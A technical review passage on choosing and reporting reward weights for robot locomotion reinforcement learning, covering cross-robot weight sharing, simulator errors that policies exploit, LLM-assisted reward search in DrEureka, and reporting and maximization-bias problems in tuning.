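Robots as similar as the A1 and Go2 can reasonably share reward weights. The Go2 is about 22% heavier, which raises its squared torques by a factor of about 1.7 if the two robots have the same proportions. That factor is small compared with the range of energy weights at which Kordos and colleagues' Go2 learned to walk.

Bohlinger and colleagues' results suggest that robots can share weights across a much wider range of bodies, though their main experiments still specify weights separately for each robot. Seven of the 14 weights vary between robots. All nine quadrupeds, from the 0.2-kilogram Petoi Bittle to the 45-kilogram ANYmal C, have the same penalty weights, and only the Bittle and one other robot have higher tracking weights. For the humanoids, the torque weight ranges from 0.00002 for the 93-kilogram Talos to 0.0004 for the 3-kilogram OP3.

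Identical reward weights give the quadrupeds different incentives. The ANYmal C is 225 times heavier than the Bittle and about six times as long, so its squared torque per joint should be roughly two million times as large. With the same weight, the Bittle's torque penalty is therefore effectively zero. The shared weight still works for the Bittle, perhaps because a tiny robot can walk acceptably without any pressure to save torque.

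Bohlinger and colleagues give three reasons for adjusting penalty weights from robot to robot. Large robots need larger torques, squared penalties add up over more joints, and unstable robots such as humanoids can get stuck if they have to balance while satisfying heavy penalties. The penalties therefore also rise from zero at different rates during training, over 12 million steps for the A1 and 80 million for Talos.

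They then trained a policy with one set of weights and one schedule for all 16 robots. When scored on the individually tuned rewards, this policy did only slightly worse than one trained on those rewards. They conclude that precise tuning is not necessary for robust walking but gives finer control over the final gait.

The shared set was deliberately cautious, combining the highest tracking weights in the individual table with the lowest torque weight and the slowest schedule. Relative to speed tracking, the A1's torque penalty is 25 times weaker in the shared set than in the A1's own row of that table. The result shows that light enough penalties let very different robots learn to walk, but the comparison uses average returns in simulation, and large tracking terms in those returns can hide differences in walking style.

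### Correcting for joints and reward scale

*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses one reward for two-, three- and four-legged robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms. The reward divides joint penalties by the number of joints and foot terms by the number of legs. With these divisions, the trained policy scored 5.02 on a common evaluation reward, compared with 1.11 without them. The share of attempts that ended early fell from 1.56% to 0.03%.

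This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of balancing the robots. Removing the division also makes every joint penalty 12 times heavier for a robot with 12 joints, and the other settings stayed the same, so some of the drop may come from excessive penalties. Dividing the terms by the same constant for every robot would separate the two effects.

Dividing by joint count also doesn't correct for mass. By the *m*^(8/3) rule, squared torque per joint would still differ about 800-fold between the lightest and heaviest robots. Training includes a curriculum that changes the reward weights, which may make the remaining mismatch easier to tolerate.

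*LocoFormer* takes a middle course: *LocoFormer* (2025) combines eight shared terms, including torque and joint acceleration, with others specific to each body type.

The world-model study instead keeps each robot's own weights and rescales its total reward, which balances the robots without finding weights that suit them all. Boston Dynamics' Spot earns about 350 per attempt under its default reward and the ANYmal D about 25, so without rescaling Spot would dominate the training. The study divides each robot's reward by a running estimate of how widely its returns vary. Three versions without this step learned almost nothing, but the unmodified learning algorithm also lacks it and still reached a reward of about 10.

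### Transferring the policy instead of the weights

A policy trained on many bodies can sometimes control a new robot without further training, in which case nobody has to choose weights for that robot. In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained one policy on 50 legged robots and up to 10 million variations of their bodies, then ran it on physical humanoids and quadrupeds that were not in the training set. This is evidence that walking skills transfer between robots, but it doesn't show that a reward tuned for one robot would train another equally well.

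Transfer also becomes less reliable as the new robot differs more from those used in training. Oh and colleagues' policy followed speed commands with an error of 0.12 m/s on the 70-kilogram B2 and 0.25 m/s on the 2.5-kilogram Solo12. Neither robot was in the training set, and the Solo12 weighs less than a quarter as much as the lightest quadruped that was. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generates bodies with many shapes and joint layouts but keeps mass distribution, joint damping and motor type fixed within each class, so its training leaves out some of the differences that make weights hard to copy.

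When Bohlinger and colleagues left either the H1 or Talos out of training, their 16-robot method could not make that humanoid walk at first. After 20 million steps of further training on the missing robot, the policy did better than one trained from scratch for the same time. That extra training needs a reward, so a team working with an unfamiliar humanoid still has to choose the weights.

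## Weights that work in simulation and fail on the robot

Weights depend on the simulator as well as on the robot. If a simulator makes some motion easier than it really is, training moves the policy towards that motion, and tuning selects weights that allow it. The mistake may only show up on the physical robot.

### How simulator errors reward bad motions

Contact with the ground is hard to simulate. Many simulators treat the ground as slightly soft, so a foot has to sink a little before the ground pushes back. *Contact-UAN* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid standing still. If its simulated feet start exactly at the surface, the ground may not produce the forces that hold up the real robot.

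Motors cause similar problems. An ideal simulated motor delivers any torque instantly, while a real one has friction, limits and delays. A 20-millisecond delay hardly matters when a leg swings once a second, but when the leg shakes 25 times a second, the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the wrong way. In a simulator that leaves out the delay, the shaking looks as easy to control as the swing.

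*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a robotic fish. The simulator calculates thrust from the tail's current speed and ignores the wake. Tail speed is proportional to the size of the stroke times its frequency, so a 40-degree stroke once a second produces the same simulated thrust as a 10-degree flutter four times a second. Real fish rely on large strokes that shed vortices, but policies that controlled the simulated motor directly learned to flutter.

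A penalty on tail speed cannot distinguish these two motions, because their speeds are equal. A penalty on acceleration could, since the flutter's acceleration is four times as large, but the designer would first have to notice which error the policy was exploiting. Maloney and colleagues instead limited the policy to rhythmic strokes below a maximum frequency. The physical fish then came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 fixed targets. They expect that the fluttering policy would have failed on the fish, but they never tested it.

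### Three rewards for one quadruped

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a Unitree A1 to follow speed commands with three different rewards:

- **Task only:** two terms, for matching the commanded linear and turning velocities.
- **Hand-written style:** the same kind of task terms plus 13 others, including penalties on torque, collisions and abrupt changes of command.
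- **Learned style:** the task terms with a weight of 0.35, plus a style term with a weight of 0.65. A neural network learned to distinguish the robot's movements from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd, and the style term rewarded movements that resembled the dog's.

The table gives their simulated results at the lowest and highest of four commanded speeds.

| Reward | Speed at 0.4 m/s command | Speed at 1.6 m/s command | Cost of transport at 0.4 and 1.6 m/s | Use on the physical robot |
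|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.42 | 1.61 | 14.03 and 5.18 | Too violent to try |
| Hand-written style | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.54 and 1.41 | Deployed |
| Learned style | 0.36 | 1.52 | 1.07 and 1.12 | Deployed |

Over all four speeds, the task-only policy's average error was about 0.02 m/s, compared with 0.06 m/s for each of the others. A search that ranked the rewards by simulated speed tracking would therefore have chosen the task-only reward, whose policy was the only one the researchers would not run on the robot.

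That policy moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. Its cost of transport at the lowest speed corresponds to about 690 watts of mechanical power for a 12-kilogram robot, compared with 74 watts for the policy trained with the hand-written reward. In this case, measuring energy as well as speed was enough to reveal the problem before any hardware test.

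With the learned style term, the designer doesn't have to set 13 separate weights, but needs recordings of a suitable motion and still has to balance style against the task. The robot with the learned style also moved slightly too slowly at all four speeds.

### The same weights with different motor models

Hwangbo and colleagues tested how much the simulated motors matter for ANYmal, a robot whose joints contain springs that make them hard to model. They compared three motor models using the same training procedure. The ideal model delivered any torque immediately. The hand-built model combined the motor's own control code with measured properties and hand-tuned delays and friction, and they spent more than a week adjusting it. The learned model was a small neural network that predicted torque from recent joint velocities and position errors. Recording its training data on the robot took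 less than four minutes.

The physical robot shook its legs violently and fell before completing a step when it ran the policies trained with the ideal and hand-built models. When it ran the policy trained with the learned model, it walked for five minutes without a failure while an operator gave it random commands.

In data recorded while the robot walked under trained policies, the ideal model's torque was off by an average of 5.74 newton-metres and the learned model's by 0.97. The robot's average torque in a walking test was only about 8 newton-metres, so a torque penalty calculated with ideal motors would often have used torques far from the real ones.

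With the same weights, the policy trained in one simulator walked and the policies trained in the other two fell, so designers are in effect choosing weights for a robot and a simulator together. But the comparison favours the learned model if the team tuned the weights with it, and heavier smoothness penalties might have made one of the other policies walk.

Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, made a similar comparison on miniPi, a small two-legged robot. They kept all 11 reward terms and their weights fixed but replaced the simulator's default motor model with one fitted to recorded joint movements. In ten runs on the physical robot, the average distance travelled rose from 1.12 to 1.64 metres, and the unwanted turn fell from 109 to 27 degrees.

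If the simulated robot was already walking straight, raising the weight on turning speed would have done little to fix the real robot's 109-degree turn, because there was little turning error to correct in simulation.

### DrEureka: searching with and without safety instructions

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested Eureka's language-model search on a physical Unitree Go1, which had to run at 2 m/s along a five-metre track. One search received only the task, while the prompt for another also specified a steady, level torso 34 centimetres above the ground, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits.

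Without these instructions, the search produced a reward with three terms, which favored forward speed, smooth commands and low body rotation. The simulated robot ran at 1.83 m/s, but it dragged three of its feet and its hip along the ground. The physical robot fell face-first at the starting line.

With the instructions, the reward multiplied terms for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. The robot ran at 1.70 m/s in simulation and 1.21 m/s on the track. As with BIRD's unnatural humanoid policies, the worse gait had scored higher in simulation. Ma and colleagues explain that overworking the motors can raise this score, which encourages a search to leave out safety terms. The two rewards differ in their terms as well as their weights, and none of the original three terms directly discourages a dragging hip.

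They then kept the safer reward and added domain randomization, which varies properties such as friction, mass and motor strength during training so that the policy doesn't depend on their exact values. They found reasonable limits by changing one property at a time and checking where an existing policy still worked. The language model then chose ranges within those limits.

| Reward | Randomization | Speed on the robot |
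|---|---|---|
| Without safety instructions | None | 0 m/s |
| With safety instructions | None | 1.21 m/s |
| With safety instructions | Language model's ranges, within tested limits | 1.66 m/s on average, 1.83 m/s at best |
| With safety instructions | Language model's ranges, no limits given | 0.09 m/s |
| Human-written | Human-chosen ranges | 1.32 m/s |

When the language model did not receive the limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved so dangerously that the researchers recorded a speed of zero. Unsuitable randomization ranges can therefore do more harm than good. The comparison doesn't include the original three-term reward with randomization, so it is unclear whether randomization alone would have prevented the dragging gait.

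### How heavy penalties make a robot timid

A penalty makes sense when a motion would be undesirable even in a perfect simulator. *Learning Vision-Based Bipedal Locomotion for Challenging Terrain* (2023) reports that a policy trained without a penalty on foot collisions could work in simulation, but stumbled much more often and did not transfer to the robot.

Penalties are less suitable for correcting a simulator that underestimates the effort of a bad motion. Suppose the invented robot from the first section, whose reward is tracking − *w* × effort, has a simulator error that lowers the measured effort of its wasteful walk from 300 to 220, close to the 200 of good walking. The robot can also walk slowly and gently, which takes only 100 units of effort but lowers the tracking score from 0.9 to 0.7.

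| Behaviour | Accurate simulator, w = 0.0006 | Faulty simulator, w = 0.0006 | Faulty simulator, w = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good walking | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Wasteful walking | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Slow, gentle walking | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Raising *w* to 0.003 makes good walking earn more than wasteful walking again, but slow walking now earns the most. No weight makes good walking the best option, because it beats wasteful walking only when *w* is above 0.0025 and slow walking only when *w* is below 0.002. The designer has to correct the simulator or add a term that targets the wasteful gait. A penalty curriculum, like the one used for ANYmal, wouldn't help because the final weights would still favour the wrong gait.

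With the learned motor model, the physical ANYmal robot ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than its previous record and close to the 1.58 m/s it reached in simulation. It used the motors' full torque of 40 newton-metres and their top speed of 12 radians per second. Penalties heavy enough to keep the robot well below these limits would probably have made it slower.

### Correcting the simulator

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, argue that designers often adjust rewards repeatedly to compensate for errors in the simulator. As an alternative, they hang the robot in the air, move its legs for 20 to 60 seconds and record the movement. A program then replays the same commands in 4,096 simulations and searches for the joint properties that best reproduce the recording. It fits inertia, damping, friction and a position offset for each joint, plus one delay for the whole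 robot, which makes 49 numbers for a robot with 12 joints.

With the corrected simulator, they needed only four reward terms: velocity tracking, energy loss, collisions and the speed at which feet touch the ground. They deployed policies on three main robots and ten others without randomizing the robots' dynamics, though they still varied ground friction and pushed the simulated robots. ANYmal's total cost of transport was 32% lower than with earlier methods. The better simulator is probably not the only reason that four terms were enough, because the energy term models losses in the motors and may replace several ordinary penalties.

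Correcting the simulator is especially useful when the task rewards extreme motion. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to throw, lift weights and pull a sled. The arm's gears have complicated friction and lag, and ordinary randomization was not enough to account for them, so the team trained a network to add corrective torques in simulation until the simulated joints moved like the real ones. In tests with the arm on a fixed base, simulated throwing distances were more accurate and real throws were longer than with the standard methods they compared.

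These methods also suggest how to choose a remedy. A designer can record commands on the robot and replay them in the simulator. If the simulated joints move differently from the real ones, the motor model needs work. If the motions match but the gait is still unacceptable, the designer should check the contact model and then the reward.

*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead adjusts the robot's low-level motor controller so that the real joint responds like the idealized one in simulation. The same policy can run on other compatible motors once engineers have adjusted their controllers.

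### Randomizing what the simulator gets wrong

Randomization is most useful for errors that designers can't measure in advance. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* compared three forms of it on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre humanoid weighing about 100 kilograms. Ordinary randomization varied properties such as mass, friction and motor damping, and a second method applied random forces. The paper's own method added torques from neural networks with random parameters, so that the errors changed with the robot's movements.

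All three methods produced policies that walked on the laboratory floor. On a soft, 6-centimetre-thick gym mat, the robot fell under every policy trained with ordinary randomization and some trained with random forces. It crossed the mat under every policy trained with the network-generated torques. The reward also penalized energy use, hard impacts and jerky commands, so the TOCABI study supports using randomization alongside penalties, not in place of them.

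Some robots don't need randomized dynamics. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) transferred policies to a Laikago quadruped without them. Too much variation can also make a policy overly cautious, as heavy penalties do, because the policy has to handle robots and surfaces it will never encounter.

Many teams combine the remedies. *Booster Lab* (2026) puts measured motor limits into the simulator for the Booster T1 humanoid and keeps a torque penalty. Zhao and colleagues traced most of their humanoid failures to inaccurate simulation of motors and contacts, and to policies too aggressive for the real motors. They addressed these failures with both randomization and penalties.

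The ANYmal and miniPi experiments, which changed the motor model and kept the reward fixed, give the best direct evidence for correcting the simulator. DrEureka gives the clearest evidence for better safety terms, since the revised reward made the robot run before the researchers added any randomization.

But an accurate simulator can make learning harder. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) point out that if a humanoid doubles in every dimension, the joint stiffness it needs grows about 16-fold, but its available motor torque grows only eightfold. The random commands that PPO uses to explore then hit the torque limits more easily. For the Apollo humanoid, they trained a policy in a simpler simulator without delays, joint friction or torque limits. Then they trained a second policy to imitate the first one's motion in an accurate simulator, and ran the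 second policy on the robot. This gives the designer two rewards to set, one for discovering the gait and another for reproducing it with realistic motors.

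## What papers report about weights and tuning effort

Weights suit a particular robot, simulator and learning algorithm, so another team can reuse them only with a full description of how they were used. Five robot-learning papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate what such descriptions contain. Three of the papers, by Sabatini and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Heyrman and colleagues, appeared in earlier sections. In *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to follow complete or partial descriptions of a motion. In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2 with an arm to keep working after a leg motor fails.

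These five papers are a small, non-random sample, so they can't show how common any omission is. All five print tables of weights and may well report more than most papers do. A dash means that an item is missing from the sections on the reward and the main training settings.

| Item | Liu and colleagues | Sabatini and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Heyrman and colleagues |
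|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel widths | Yes | Yes | Yes | All but turning speed and gripper pose | Yes |
| Time-step factor | 0.02 s | None in the formula | Yes, length not given | 0.005 s | – |
| Schedule of weights | – | – | Penalties rise over 10,000 steps | Two stages | No curriculum |
| Tuning runs | – | – | – | – | – |
| Person-hours | – | – | – | – | – |
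| Seeds | – | Several, number not given | – | – | Five in one comparison |
| Code | Promised | Released | On project site | Project page linked | Promised |

Readers can easily find the final weights, but not how much work went into choosing them. Liu and colleagues report that one full training run takes 122 hours on eight graphics processors. Readers can't work out the total tuning time from this, because twenty such runs would take 102 days, while a few short trials might take a week. Hwangbo and colleagues did report their effort, estimating two days of design and tuning for ANYmal's walking policies.

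### A factor of fifty

Liu and colleagues multiply their whole reward by 0.02 seconds, the length of one step at 50 Hz. Their penalty on changes of command has a printed weight of −0.1, which becomes −0.002 per step. Copying −0.1 into a program that omits this factor makes the penalty 50 times larger.

Suppose that each of the G1's 29 joint commands changes by 0.2 between two steps. The squared changes add up to 1.16, which gives a penalty of 0.116 before the time-step factor and 0.0023 after it. The positive terms can add up to 7.5 before the factor and 0.15 after it. With the factor on every term, the penalty equals 1.5% of the largest possible reward. If only this term lacks the factor, the penalty equals 77%, which gives the policy a strong incentive to keep its commands almost constant.

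If the factor is missing from every term, the ratios between the terms are still right, but the total is 50 times too large. This matters for algorithms sensitive to reward scale, such as SAC with a fixed temperature.

The factor can also reverse a comparison between papers. For the same robot, Sabatini and colleagues print a weight of −0.005 on changes of command, so the penalty of Liu and colleagues looks 20 times heavier. But if the formula that Sabatini and colleagues print is complete, the penalty of Liu and colleagues is 2.5 times lighter, at −0.002 against −0.005. The 20-times figure is more likely correct, because Sabatini and colleagues train in Isaac Lab, and Zhu and colleagues, who use the same framework, note that the environment scales the weights by the time step.

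Readers can misapply a scaling factor even when a paper states it. Zhong and colleagues multiply their weights by 0.005 seconds, the time step of the physics simulation, but their policy acts every 0.02 seconds. A reader who multiplies by 0.02 instead would make the reward four times too large.

### Widths, signs and schedules

Kernel widths have a similar problem, because papers put the same number into different formulas. The next table shows how much of a tracking reward remains under each formula at a speed error of 0.5 m/s when the reported number is 0.25.

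| Formula | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| exp(−\|e\|/0.25) | 14% |
| exp(−e²/0.25²) | 2% |
| exp(−e²/0.25) | 37% |

Zhu and colleagues print the first formula, and Zhong and colleagues print the second. Sabatini and colleagues give the width as 0.5 and square it, which makes their formula equivalent to the third. Zhong and colleagues divide by the squared width for forward speed but by the unsquared width for turning speed, within the same table. Heyrman and colleagues describe their kernels as Gaussian, which would mean squaring the error, but their printed formula does not square it.

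Printed signs can also be wrong. Zhong and colleagues describe one term as a penalty on feet that move while touching the ground, but print it as the squared foot speed with a weight of +4.0, which would reward sliding. Their code presumably uses a different sign or formula.

The length of a schedule depends on whether it is counted in policy updates or simulation steps. Zhu and colleagues raise their penalties over "10,000 training steps". This means 10,000 updates if each step is a policy update, but only about 417 if the steps are simulation steps and each update uses 24 of them, as in the settings of Heyrman and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues give two different starting points for their second stage, which changes several weights. It begins after 8,000 updates according to the reward appendix and after 10,000 according to the list of training settings.

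### The best of many noisy runs

The number of tuning runs matters even to readers who never intend to reuse the weights, because it affects how far they can trust the reported score. If a team tries many settings and reports the highest score, part of that score is luck. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this effect, called maximization bias, with the inequality

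E[max Ḡ(h)] ≥ max E[G(h)]

Here *h* is a setting, such as a set of weights, G(*h*) is the score of one training run with it, Ḡ(*h*) is the average score over the team's runs with it, and E is the expected value. On average, the best measured score is at least as high as the true score of the best setting.

Suppose that every set of weights a designer tries has the same true success rate of 70%, and that results from single runs are normally distributed around that rate with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The winning set's average score is then as follows.

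| Sets of weights tried | One seed per set | Five seeds per set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 72.6% |
| 20 | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 75.6% |

A designer who tries 20 sets of weights with one seed each sees an apparent gain of more than 9 points, even though no set is better than any other. Hand-tuning often resembles the one-seed column because designers usually look at a single new run after changing a weight.

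The usual remedy is to choose the best setting, train it again with fresh seeds, and report only the new scores. In the example, the result falls back to about 70%. Patterson and colleagues consider this two-stage method much better than tuning by hand, but point out that the first stage may pick the wrong setting, in which case a hundred runs in the second stage give a precise score for a setting that isn't the best.

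They propose a way to measure that uncertainty without a new search. The team makes, say, ten runs for every setting. For each setting, it then draws ten of those runs at random with replacement and averages their scores, and it records the highest average. Repeating this many times shows how much the winning score depends on which runs happened to go well.

### When only one side gets tuned

Retraining with fresh seeds removes the luck from a score, but it doesn't make a comparison fair. Suppose the sets of weights differ, with true success rates that vary around 70% by a standard deviation of 5 points, and that chance adds another 5 points as before. The best of 20 single runs scores 83.2% on average. Retrained with fresh seeds, those weights score 76.6% on average, which is still above the 70% average for all sets.

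If the new method had 20 tries and the baseline (the older method it is compared with) had one, the new method still leads by 6.6 points. This lead would appear again in another test, but all of it comes from tuning the reward, because the baseline would also have reached 76.6% with 20 tries.

Patterson and colleagues compared a supposedly new algorithm with DQN, a standard algorithm, on the simulated landing task LunarLander. The new algorithm looked much better when DQN used settings tuned for a different task, but DQN improved greatly once they retuned it for LunarLander. They recommend testing the same number of settings for every method and, for automated search, giving every method the same number of search rounds, training steps and seeds.

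Researchers also know their own method best and have spent months choosing tasks on which it does well. Patterson and colleagues suggest offsetting this advantage by comparing methods on tasks for which the baseline's developers tuned it, or by deliberately putting the new method at a disadvantage. Sabatini and colleagues did something close to this when they tested SAC on rewards that others had designed for PPO. If SAC matches PPO on those rewards, the result can't be due to reward tuning that favoured SAC.

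Sabatini and colleagues describe their SAC settings as a single configuration for all robots, but their appendix lists a separate value for the two humanoids. It also lists separate values for PPO. Readers would need to know how many settings were tried for each algorithm to judge whether both had the same chance to perform well.

Such information would be most useful when methods score nearly the same, as in the results of Heyrman and colleagues. They compared several encoders, the parts of a network that summarise the motion to be copied, and trained all of them on the same reward. Their own encoder had the highest average score, but the closest competitor was within one standard deviation on both types of robot. If the team adjusted the reward while watching its own encoder, that alone could explain such a small lead.

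### How researchers on self-driving cars described their tuning

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. For ten of them, they tried to establish the complete reward and related details, usually by writing to the authors. Only one of the ten papers had thoroughly described the reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an attempt.

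Knox and colleagues also received explanations of how the rewards in eight publications were designed. In all eight cases, the designers had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Knox and colleagues suspect that the same process produced any reward published without an account of its origin. Eight replies from one field are limited evidence, though 22 of the 24 designers in Booth and colleagues' later survey also worked by trial and error.

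Knox and colleagues object that trial and error adjusts the problem to suit a candidate solution. They also suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial policies, which would mean that nobody compared the chosen reward with the alternatives at that length of training. They accept trial and error for terms that only help the algorithm learn, provided the designer keeps these separate from the measure of success. They also accept it when watching the policy teaches the designer something about what the task should reward.

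Nine of the ten papers described their rewards completely enough to test them without training anything. The test compared the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the total for one that stays parked, and seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher total. A list of weights alone might not be enough for this calculation, because the totals also depend on the length of a time step and on when an attempt ends.

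### Does releasing the code solve the problem?

Releasing the code settles most of the ambiguities above about the final weights. Anyone can look up whether the program squares the error, which sign a term has and where the time step enters. For this purpose, code is better than a longer appendix, since the printed tables contain mistakes that running the program would expose.

But the code has to be the version that trained the published policy, and two of the five papers only promise a release. The final code also leaves out discarded attempts, so it can't show how many tries it took to find a weight or whether the authors tuned the baseline at all.

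Another reply, which is partly right, is that logging every trial is a burden. Designers stop some runs after ten minutes because the robot is obviously failing, and it isn't clear whether those count as trials. They also start from weights that other teams tuned, and nobody can reconstruct how much effort that took. Hours spent on tuning are even harder to separate from the rest of a project.

An approximate count takes much less work, however. Zhao and colleagues' software already saves the settings and exact code of every run, so the team only has to count the saved runs and report which ones it stopped early. Reporting the effort is even easier for automated searches such as DEHB, because the search budget is one of their settings.

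How much a paper needs to report also depends on its claim. Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show that a system can do something, from scientific studies, which try to explain how algorithms behave. If a humanoid carries a box across a room, it has shown that it can, regardless of how many rewards its designers tried. But if the paper also claims that its method beats another, the number of tries each method got is part of the evidence.

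### What another team would need

1. The formula, sign, weight and kernel width of every reward term, with units and whether the program sums or averages over joints.
2. The length of a control step, and whether the program multiplies the reward by it.
3. Any schedule for the weights, with starting and final values and the unit of time, such as policy updates.
4. The discount factor, the other settings of the learning algorithm, and the conditions that end an attempt.
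5. The source of the first set of weights, the approximate number and length of the tuning runs, and the hours people spent on them, for the new method and for each baseline.
6. The metric or judgement that decided which weights to keep, the number of seeds behind that decision, and the number of fresh seeds behind the published scores.
7. The exact version of the code, simulator and robot model that produced the published policy.
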